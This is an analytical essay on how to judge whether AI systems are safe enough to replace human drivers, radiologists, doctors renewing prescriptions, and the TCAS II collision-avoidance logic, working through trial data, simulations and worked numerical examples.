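RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures in its model. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving 40 years after launch. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000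 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

Waiting never saved more lives in the long term in any of the futures, mainly because cars released early start replacing human drivers sooner and their software improves with the miles they drive. Waiting did about as well only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. That now looks less implausible, because Waymo achieved a large reduction in injury crashes with a fleet confined to a few cities. Even so, holding back a system that is already that good still leads to more deaths.

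Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a driverless vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the report, which was peer reviewed.

The two sides disagree about how quickly developers will improve a system after launch, and the region with 35 pedestrian deaths shows why this matters. Suppose a software fix would bring those deaths back to 20 without affecting anyone else, reducing total deaths to 65 a year. If the region waits a year for the fix, it has 100 deaths in the first year and 65 in each of the next two, for a total of 230. If it launches now and the fix still arrives after a year, it has 210. But if the developer takes three years because it already has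 permission to operate, the region has 240, and waiting would have been better. RAND's model assumes that use speeds up improvement. Someone who favours strict conditions before launch may expect developers to lose interest in a problem once they no longer have to solve it.

Supporters of early use also object to judging crashes one at a time. Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 serious crashes a year. AI drivers would avoid 90 of them but cause 10 new ones that a careful person would easily have avoided, for a total of 20. Investigators, lawyers and reporters would examine the 10 new crashes, but the people who would have been in the 90 avoided crashes would never know they had been spared. If the city banned the cars after one of the new crashes, the yearly total would return to 100.

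### Judging each crash against a reasonable driver

Widen and Koopman have proposed holding a computer driver to the same standard of care as a person, with the manufacturer responsible if it falls short. Koopman suggests first asking, for each crash, whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided severe harm in comparable circumstances, so a good overall record would not be a defence.

The Cruise crash is a useful test of this proposal. The dragging is the easy part to judge, because Exponent's finding about an alert driver means the car fails the proposal's standard.

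Exponent concluded that reasonable drivers would probably also have hit the woman in the first impact. She entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it while it was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second. Exponent cites research in which most drivers respond to an obvious hazard within 1.5 seconds. At that speed, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond would have travelled about 40 feet before braking.

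That calculation starts when she re-entered the lane, but Koopman starts earlier. The car had been accelerating while she crossed its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. When she left the lane, 5.3 seconds before the impact, it was doing about 13.5 mph and still gaining speed. If it had stayed at 13.5 mph, it would have been roughly 42 feet away when the Nissan threw her back. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have covered 30 of those feet while reacting and could have stopped in the other 12 by braking hard, at about half the force of gravity.

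A driver who merely stopped accelerating near a stranded pedestrian might never have touched her. The result of the comparison depends on when the imaginary driver takes over, as it did with the Waymo outside the school in Santa Monica. A court using this test would need to start the comparison when the danger first became visible, or manufacturers would have an incentive to start it too late.

The test can also be too lenient. Koopman reads Exponent's data to mean that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact, though Exponent's summary is more doubtful. No person could have reacted that fast, but software might. Excusing the car because a person would also have hit her gives up one of the main advantages of replacing the person. In a later essay, Koopman asks whether the car did everything reasonable to avoid the crash, which would be a better standard where software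 can easily outperform people.

If the test only decides who pays, it need not block a large net gain. If human drivers were negligent in 60 of the city's 100 serious crashes, they and their insurers paid for 60, whereas the manufacturer would pay for 10. Juries may award more against a company than against a neighbour, but the average award would have to be more than six times as high for the manufacturer to pay more than the drivers did. The objection is much stronger when the test decides whether a fleet may operate, because any large fleet will fail it sooner or later. A single failure should lead to compensation and a fix. Suspension makes more sense when the same failure is likely to happen again before the manufacturer can fix it.

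### How much safer people want a machine to be

A survey by Liu, Yang and Xu, which Koopman and Widen cite, found that people might tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers (75% to 80% fewer deaths), but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement (99% fewer). The 10% improvement in RAND's early-release policy falls far short of either. People may act differently when offered a cheap robotaxi ride than their survey answers suggest, so the exact multiples deserve less weight than the size of the gap.

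Part of the demand looks reasonable, because a sober, careful driver whose risk is half the average would be less safe in a car that was only 10% better than average. But many drivers overrate themselves, so they would ask for too much.

People also resist risks that others impose on them, which explains why a motorist who is no longer driving might expect more from a machine. This explains less about pedestrians, who never chose to share the road with human drivers either.

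Correlated failures are a better reason to require a safety margin. Suppose an AI fleet causes 80 deaths in an ordinary year, compared with 100 for human drivers, but has a 5% chance each year of receiving a faulty update that kills another 500 people. The update risk adds an average of 25 deaths a year, so the fleet averages 105, more than human drivers. A fleet that caused only 25 deaths in an ordinary year would average 50 and still be much safer than human drivers. Several good years would not be enough to tell how large the update risk was.

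Uncertainty about the comparison is another good reason to want a margin. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A company that compared its cars on safe roads with drivers on dangerous ones could report a fivefold advantage even if its cars were no safer. Someone who can't check the company's method might therefore sensibly want a margin of about that size.

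None of these reasons justifies requiring anything close to a hundredfold improvement, and most of them weaken as evidence accumulates. Once independent researchers have made like-for-like comparisons and the fleet has stayed safe through many updates, a regulator who still demands a fourfold margin is choosing to accept deaths that the cars would probably have prevented.

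## AI systems compared with clinicians

Waymo's researchers had to build their human baseline from police records and estimated mileage. Medical researchers can often measure their baseline directly, by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the AI system. A large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening did this, and it is among the strongest comparisons of AI with human work in any field.

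### The Swedish mammography trial

In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested software that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University, which ran the trial, notes that breast radiologists are in short supply.

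The AI replaced part of the second reading, and a radiologist still looked at every image. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. Dropping the second reader for everyone would have cut the workload by about half, so roughly one mammogram in eight must still have had two readers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis excluded 19 of them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

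This outcome suits a replacement argument because it doesn't depend on the radiologists' judgement or the software's output. A subtle fault that the haulage firm's drivers overlook never enters the log, but a missed tumour that grows quickly will usually come to a doctor's attention within two years, whichever arrangement was in use.

The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

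| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, so the AI-supported rate could be at most 1.2 times the rate with two radiologists. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.2, so the AI-supported arrangement met the criterion for non-inferiority.

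MASAI passed narrowly. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the confidence interval past the margin. The trial also doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a ratio of 0.88 could easily be due to chance. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial of an arrangement exactly as good as two radiologists would have needed about 223,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of passing. MASAI passed with about a quarter of that number because the AI group had a somewhat lower rate of interval cancers than the other group.

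The increase in cancers found at screening is much harder to explain by chance, but its benefit to patients is less clear. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others were probably tumours that the next round of screening would have found, and finding those early may help. Some may never have caused any trouble, so the women would have been treated unnecessarily. The expert panel takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a harmless tumour would also be small and not have spread. Results from the next round would help to settle whether finding the extra cancers benefits patients.

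*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in a screening study. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The researchers running the study treated these results as evidence that detection had not fallen, which was all they needed to know to continue it.

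The MASAI trial supports nearly all the premises of a replacement argument. The predecessor was double reading, the accepted practice in the programme, and the researchers measured its performance instead of assuming it. Both groups came from the same population over the same months. The trial also tested the whole arrangement, including any changes in how radiologists worked because they could see a risk score, so it would have detected the loss of some kinds of safeguard.

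The result therefore supports replacing most second readings in a programme like Sweden's, with this software and radiologists of similar experience. Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), says the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. They can't support reading mammograms without a human, because a human read every woman's mammogram in the trial. They are also hard to apply in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to replace.

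### Doctors without their tools

In most comparisons of AI with doctors, researchers give both the same stored scans or written cases and count the correct answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until it was ready to diagnose. A second AI model held the full case and revealed only what the system asked for.

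The Microsoft system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly in its most accurate setting. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20% on some of the same cases.

The 20% score probably understates how often doctors get hard cases right at work. The doctors tested were generalists, and the rules barred them from using search engines, textbooks, AI or colleagues. In practice, a family doctor who sees a patient with an unexplained fever and rash will look things up and then refer the patient to a specialist. Premise 1 therefore fails, because the test didn't measure the predecessor's performance. A replacement argument would need the success rate of the whole chain of doctors, including referrals.

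Premise 3, that the AI system does the same job in the same conditions, is also false. Every patient in the test was sick, with a diagnosis interesting enough to publish. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 patients at an ordinary clinic have a rare disease, and an AI system detects both but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would send about 50 people for unnecessary tests, some of them invasive. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, a test without healthy patients can't measure how often such false alarms occur.

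Reading studies that use stored scans have similar problems. The radiologist may have no earlier scans to compare with, may know that the set contains far more cancers than usual, and knows that a mistake won't harm a patient.

These studies are still useful for deciding which systems to test in a proper trial. A search engine probably would not have closed the whole gap between 20% and 85%. And for someone who lives four hours from the nearest specialist, the alternative to the AI system may be a long wait or no diagnosis at all, rather than a chain of referrals. That is a good reason to test the system where specialists are scarce, and to include those waits when measuring how well clinicians do.

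### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further towards replacing clinicians. A state office can waive professional licensing rules for companies that want to test AI, and in January 2026 it announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

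The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Human review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
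| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of these phases differ. A Doctronic founder told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would be well over 250 patients in total.

The pilot covers about 190 medicines and excludes controlled substances. According to Medical Economics (2026), the pilot also excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs, injectables and drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, but the list attached to the agreement includes the pain medicines ibuprofen and naproxen. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone for which doctors order regular blood tests, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The list is a better source than the press summaries for assessing the pilot.

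Doctronic's main evidence before launch was that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. State officials have repeated the figure, but *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports critics' objection that it had not been peer reviewed. More basically, the figure comes from 500 urgent-care video consultations, not from prescription renewals. Deciding how to treat a sore throat is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another three months. In the same 500 cases, the software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's only 81% of the time, so two treatment plans could evidently count as matching even when the diagnoses differed.

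Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it overly cautious in 31% of those. Overall, the software and the first doctor to review each case agreed about 85% of the time.

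Doctronic also reports a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that either the first or the second doctor found appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected to the software's recommendation. If the second doctor had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned a few, which would have counted against the software. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent review.

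### Why agreement with doctors is not safety

Suppose 10,000 patients ask for renewals, and 50 of the renewals would be dangerous. Doctors catch 40 of the 50 and approve everything else. Two imaginary AI systems take over:

| | Dangerous renewals approved | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10 | – |
| AI system that approves every request | 50 | 99.6% |
| AI system that stops all 50 and approves the rest | 0 | 99.9% |

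The agreement rates of these two systems differ by only 0.3 percentage points, even though one does five times as much harm as the doctors and the other does none. Nearly all renewals are safe, so almost any system will agree with doctors about nearly all of them. Doctronic's software clearly doesn't approve everything, since it passes more than a quarter of requests to a doctor, but nobody can tell from its agreement rate how well it handles the few dangerous renewals. The state could find out by planting test patients whose renewals would be dangerous, as the haulage firm could plant faulty routes, and counting how many the software stops.

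Agreement is also weak evidence of safety when both sides rely on the same information. Doctronic's doctors judged each prescription renewal on what the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor reading its notes would see no reason to refuse the renewal, and the patient could bleed to death.

A count of harm to patients would be better evidence. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reports that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where the software and a doctor disagreed, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". These results are encouraging, but a doctor had approved each of those renewals, so they are evidence about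 the software and a doctor working together. Harm from a bad renewal may also appear weeks later in an emergency room where the staff don't know about the pilot, so it might not be reported to the office.

Even if every harmful renewal were reported, finding none among 250 patients would show only that the rate is below about 1.2%, by the rule of three. Finding none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases would lower that limit to 0.24%. We don't know whether doctors do better or worse, because nobody measured how often their renewals do harm. The agreement lists what Doctronic must track in each phase, including its rate of agreement with doctors, but sets no required result for any of these measures, so it also sets no margin for comparing the system with doctors.

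Doctors may not be hard to outperform at renewing prescriptions. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew them without any contact with the patient. Software that asks eight sets of questions for every renewal could well catch more problems than a doctor handling forty requests at the end of the day. Doctronic also argues that people come to harm when they run out of medicine and can't get an appointment, and a fair baseline would include those gaps in treatment. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of such benefits because it had left most of the measurements for later phases.

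The most prominent objection came from the state's own medical advisers, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the pilot only after it began and asking the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That answers the board's concern about phase one, but not its concern about what comes after.

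The board's chair told the Associated Press (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. A renewal appointment lets a doctor notice things the patient wouldn't think to mention. This is unrecorded work, like the work driverless cars left undone at fire scenes, and premise 5 fails if it disappears. The agreement partly protects this work by limiting how many times patients can renew before they must see a clinician. The state has also taken some medicines off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

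Doctronic's software is the best-known case of AI replacing doctors, but as of October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal it recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). One of Doctronic's founders says the company can tune the software to approve more renewals, given how often doctors found it too cautious. That may be sensible, but the results so far come from the cautious version and may not hold for later phases.

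A high failure rate would matter much less in Utah's newer pilot with another company, Nolla Health, whose app prescribes for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app is limited to eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews.

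### When doctors get used to the AI

All these comparisons treat the doctors' performance as fixed. A study from Poland suggests that it may change once the AI arrives.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspected growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence from randomised trials that such help works comes from colonoscopy and breast screening. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the help is switched off. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 and afterwards used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with colonoscopies from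 the three months after, both sets done without AI.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A bigger worry than chance is that this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. The result hardest to explain by lost skill alone is the detection rate with AI, which was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. If AI helps, as the randomised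 trials indicate, something other than lost skill probably lowered detection in the later period, and it would have affected the colonoscopies without AI too.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, which would be easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that AI makes doctors worse.

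A hospital can't wait for that study before deciding what its doctors will do when the AI fails. Suppose a clinic found adenomas in 28% of patients before it had AI, finds them in 32% with it, and would now find them in only 22% with it switched off. If the system is down one day in ten, the clinic still averages 31%, more than before. But patients examined on days when it is down get a worse examination than if the clinic had never bought the system. And if the hospital has to withdraw the AI permanently, perhaps because of a faulty update, the detection rate would fall to 22% rather than return to 28%.

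The baseline can also shift. A replacement system that finds adenomas in 25% of patients would do better than the clinic's doctors do now, but worse than they used to. Comparing each new system with the doctors' current performance would, over several purchases, allow the same gradual decline that the European railway regulation prevents. The clinic can guard against this by keeping its original detection rate as the standard, and by scheduling some colonoscopies without AI so that doctors stay in practice and the clinic notices if their detection rate falls. The number of these colonoscopies should be small because those patients would lose the benefit of the AI.

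The same question applies to MASAI. Its radiologists had trained in a system where two people read every mammogram. The trial couldn't test whether someone who trains with the software from the first day will be as good a sole reader.

### One argument among several

A comparison of accuracy can support one part of a larger assurance case. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents such a case for a hospital using software that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer. It starts from the point that approval by a medical regulator gives assurance about how the software was developed, but new hazards can arise from the way a particular hospital uses it. In England, hospitals must do their own safety analysis before using such a system.

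Accuracy figures help with only some of those hazards. A study showing that the software recognises cancer as reliably as a pathologist is evidence that its output is useful. It does not show how the software will perform if the laboratory's scanner produces blurred images of a kind the study never included, whether a result will be attached to the wrong patient's record, or whether a tired pathologist will overrule the software when it marks a cancerous sample as clear. Each of these hazards needs its own evidence, such as trials on the laboratory's scanner, checks on the record system, and observation of pathologists at work.

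Since the pathologist still makes the diagnosis, the hospital has to show that the pathologist remains an effective check on the software, not that the software alone is as safe as a person. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that the pathologist will remain an effective check. The hospital could test this by occasionally asking pathologists to report on a set of old biopsies without the software, and comparing their results with those from before the software was introduced.

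## Replacing an existing technology with an AI system

When an AI system replaces another machine, the comparison is easier because engineers can run the old machine on exactly the same inputs as the new one. Suppose a rival of the haulage firm plans its routes with an old rule-based program. The rival could run ten years of orders through both programs overnight. Unlike human planners, the old program wouldn't get tired, remember the answers or take more care when watched. It also has a specification and a service record, so its risk is much easier to establish than theirs.

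A harder problem is that people have adapted to the old system's faults. If the old program has always ignored a weight limit that applies only in spring, the dispatchers may have learned to correct those routes by hand, without writing this down. That knowledge won't help them with a new program that gets the limit right and makes different mistakes. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) point out in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that the safety of an AI-based system depends on the people, procedures and other systems around it, so it is not an intrinsic property of the system. The safety of the system being replaced also depends on its surroundings.

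### The rules of TCAS II

Airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If a collision looks possible within about a minute, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off, called a resolution advisory. Pilots must follow it even if air traffic control has told them something else.

TCAS II works by fixed rules. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, explains that the system estimates the time until two aircraft are closest. It issues an advisory if the aircraft look likely to pass too close and that time falls below a threshold, which ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. According to Kochenderfer (2010), many organisations developed the logic over several decades.

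Engineers found some faults in TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, only after airlines had started using it. Drumm (1996) describes one that arose when a climbing aircraft and a descending one were both due to level off, 1,000 feet apart. TCAS had no data on the planned level-offs, so it calculated their paths as if both would keep going, and could instruct the pilots to cross each other's altitude. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, required airlines to install a corrected version by the end of 1994.

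People have changed how aircraft are flown to suit TCAS. *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compares TCAS II with its successor and gives two examples. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, recommends that pilots who know of nearby traffic slow their climb or descent to 1,500 feet a minute for the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, which avoids many needless alerts. Engineers have also developed an autopilot function that slows the aircraft according to TCAS II's thresholds. A successor with different thresholds has to operate alongside both adaptations, which may not suit it.

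### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The successor is ACAS X, and the version for large airliners is ACAS Xa. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, rather than rules for when to climb or descend. They also assigned a penalty to every undesirable event, with a much larger one for a near collision than for an alert or a reversed instruction. A computer then used dynamic programming to work out the advice with the best expected result for each situation, and stored the answers in large tables. In flight, ACAS Xa estimates where the two aircraft are and looks up what to do.

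ACAS X is a useful case for AI because engineers replaced rules that people wrote with advice that a computer calculated. It is not a neural network, it was not trained on examples, and its tables don't change in flight. The NLR paper describes dynamic programming as a relative of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) that applies to systems whose behaviour is completely known. Pilots' behaviour isn't completely known. The designers also didn't know the right costs at the start, so they repeatedly simulated the system, judged the results and adjusted the costs.

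### Nine million simulated encounters

Real near collisions are too rare for comparing the two systems, so EUROCONTROL simulated them. It used more than 12 million flight hours of radar recordings from six air traffic control organisations to build an encounter model, which records how often aircraft approach each other at particular heights, speeds and angles. It then sampled 9 million dangerous encounters from the model, in all of which the aircraft would pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

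Many of the recorded aircraft carried TCAS II, so the recordings included pilots' responses to its advisories. EUROCONTROL removed the effects of these advisories because it would otherwise have tested ACAS Xa on encounters that TCAS II had already partly resolved.

EUROCONTROL then ran the same encounters with TCAS II and with ACAS Xa. The simulated pilots began to respond five seconds after the first advisory. A near mid-air collision meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The main measure was the risk ratio:

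risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

The numerator of the risk ratio includes unresolved near collisions, which the system failed to prevent, and induced ones, which would not have happened without it. A system that prevented 95 of 100 near collisions and induced 3 new ones would have a risk ratio of 8%.

Without either system, the simulated airspace had 3,835 near collisions. With TCAS II, about 4.9% of these remained (the risk ratio), or roughly 188. With ACAS Xa, between 3.7% and 4.2% remained, or roughly 142 to 161, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast their satellite positions. EUROCONTROL puts the improvement over TCAS II at 16% to 24%. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system but one pilot ignored its advice, the risk was up to 47% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II.

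A risk ratio means little outside the set of encounters that produced it. In simulations of 500,000 American encounters, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found a risk ratio of 1.59% for the current version of TCAS II when both crews responded. That is lower than ACAS Xa's figure in Europe, so the older system looks better, but the European figure also includes encounters in which only one aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

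The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Holland (2013) reported that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 59% compared with TCAS, far more than EUROCONTROL found nine years later. Differences in the versions and encounters tested may explain much of the gap. The 2013 figure also came from a tuning exercise, and designers who adjust a system to do well in simulation can easily overestimate its performance elsewhere.

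The NLR paper gives another reason for caution. It added random sensor errors and more varied pilot responses to the simulations, and found that the usual methods often underestimate near collisions, more so for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. The size of this bias may have changed since, because the paper tested a development version of ACAS Xa. It also found that pilots who don't respond to the system's advice add much more risk than the choice between the two systems. An airline might therefore gain more from getting its pilots to follow the advice than from buying ACAS Xa.

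### A separate test for unnecessary alerts

A system could achieve a very low risk ratio by issuing an advisory whenever another aircraft came near. Pilots would soon stop taking it seriously, but the simulation would not show this, because its pilots always obey. EUROCONTROL therefore counted alerts separately, using real encounters from the radar recordings. TCAS II would have issued 1,624 advisories and ACAS Xa 638, about 60% fewer. Where one aircraft was levelling off 1,000 feet from another, the main source of unwanted alerts in Europe, the reduction was 86%.

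The European acceptance criteria, which a research programme wrote in 2015, required at least a 5% improvement in both collision risk and alerts. This is stricter than requiring the new system to be no worse, and it seems sensible when the existing system already works well and replacing it could introduce unforeseen faults.

### Where ACAS Xa does worse

EUROCONTROL also looked for measures on which ACAS Xa was worse, and found several. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, in encounters where both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, the risk ratio rose from 0.36% to as much as 0.46%. ACAS Xa itself caused the extra near collisions. When one aircraft was climbing or descending after another, it sometimes told a pilot to level off in a way that required crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

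The rise is less than 0.1 percentage points, and EUROCONTROL compares it with an improvement of 1.8 points when one pilot ignores the advice. ACAS Xa therefore reduces risk overall if more than about one pilot in 18 doesn't comply. The NLR paper cites an analysis of 1,176 real advisories in Europe, in which pilots had ignored or gone against 10% of first advisories after eight seconds. So ACAS Xa probably reduces risk at these heights too, though only because some pilots don't follow its advice.

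The failure to alert is harder to dismiss. The radar data contained 86 very close encounters. TCAS II gave no corrective advice in 2 of them, and ACAS Xa gave none in 13. An acceptance criterion that SESAR, the European research programme, had classed as essential required advice in at least 95% of such encounters, and ACAS Xa gave it in 85%. Two expert working groups accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts, because the aircraft were converging very slowly and the simulations showed no substantial effect on collision risk. Their reasoning is plausible, but relaxing a limit after a test defeats the purpose of fixing it beforehand. In the experts' defence, SESAR had written the criteria to guide development and hadn't addressed approval for use.

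Pilots who follow ICAO's advice to slow their climb or descent before levelling off also do slightly worse with ACAS Xa. In 12 million flight hours, it would have issued 6 alerts to aircraft that were already climbing or descending slowly, compared with 1 for TCAS II. These alerts are very rare, but they are an example of how a habit people developed around an old system can work less well with a new one.

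Comparing the systems can't reveal a limit they share. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports an FAA manager's evidence that both TCAS and ACAS Xa would have given only a traffic alert, because both withhold resolution advisories close to the ground. ACAS Xa is no worse than TCAS in such a collision, but neither tells the pilots how to avoid it.

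ICAO accepted ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS II in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), citing a reduction of about 20% in near collisions. FlightGlobal reports that American and European regulators now permit it. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS X from its introduction, citing two recent faults in TCAS II equipment that careful validation missed and that took over a year to find and correct.

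### Compressing the tables into a neural network

ACAS Xu, a related version for drones, gives instructions to turn left or right. Its tables were too large for some aircraft computers, so in 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate them. The network took up about a thousandth of the space and performed slightly better than the tables in their simulations.

The network added a new source of error. Engineers can inspect every entry in a table, but a network produces an answer for any combination of inputs, and any of those answers may differ from the table's. In 2017 Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, a method of searching for such differences. It can prove that a statement is true for every input in a range, for example that the network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away, or find an input for which the statement is false. They applied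 it to 45 small networks that together replaced the tables, and they proved some statements and found exceptions to others.

A network can pass such checks and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. In 2022 Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters with an early research prototype of the compressed system. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flew straight, and still found collisions. Their result shows that a system can perform well on average in simulation and still fail in easy conditions. It doesn't establish that the original tables would have avoided the same collisions.

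### Fewer mistakes, but different ones

Suppose the rival haulier tests its old and new routing programs on the same 1,000 difficult orders. The old program gets 5% wrong and the new one 4%.

| | New program right | New program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old program wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The new program makes 40 mistakes, compared with the old one's 50, but 30 of the 40 are on orders that the old one handled correctly. If the dispatchers know the old program's weak points and catch 90% of its mistakes, 5 get through. If they catch 90% of the new program's 10 familiar mistakes but only half of the 30 unfamiliar ones, 16 get through. To keep the number at 5, they would have to catch 87% of the unfamiliar mistakes, which is close to the 90% they reached with the old program after years of practice.

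The table also shows how strong the haulier's evidence is, because a paired test depends on the orders where the programs disagree. The new program is right on 40 of these and the old one on 30, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the new program had corrected 10 of the old one's mistakes and made no new ones, the error rates would still be 5% and 4%, but there would be strong evidence of an improvement. Two companies could therefore report the same error rates from tests of the same size, even though one had much stronger evidence than the other.

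TCAS II itself shows how an average can hide a difference. Version 7.0 often failed to reverse its advice when the other aircraft didn't comply. Engineers developed version 7.1 after a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, in which one crew had followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. In American simulations where both crews responded, the risk ratio was 1.61% for version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1. These figures make the update look barely worthwhile, but they only cover cases where both crews complied, so they can't reveal much about that fault.

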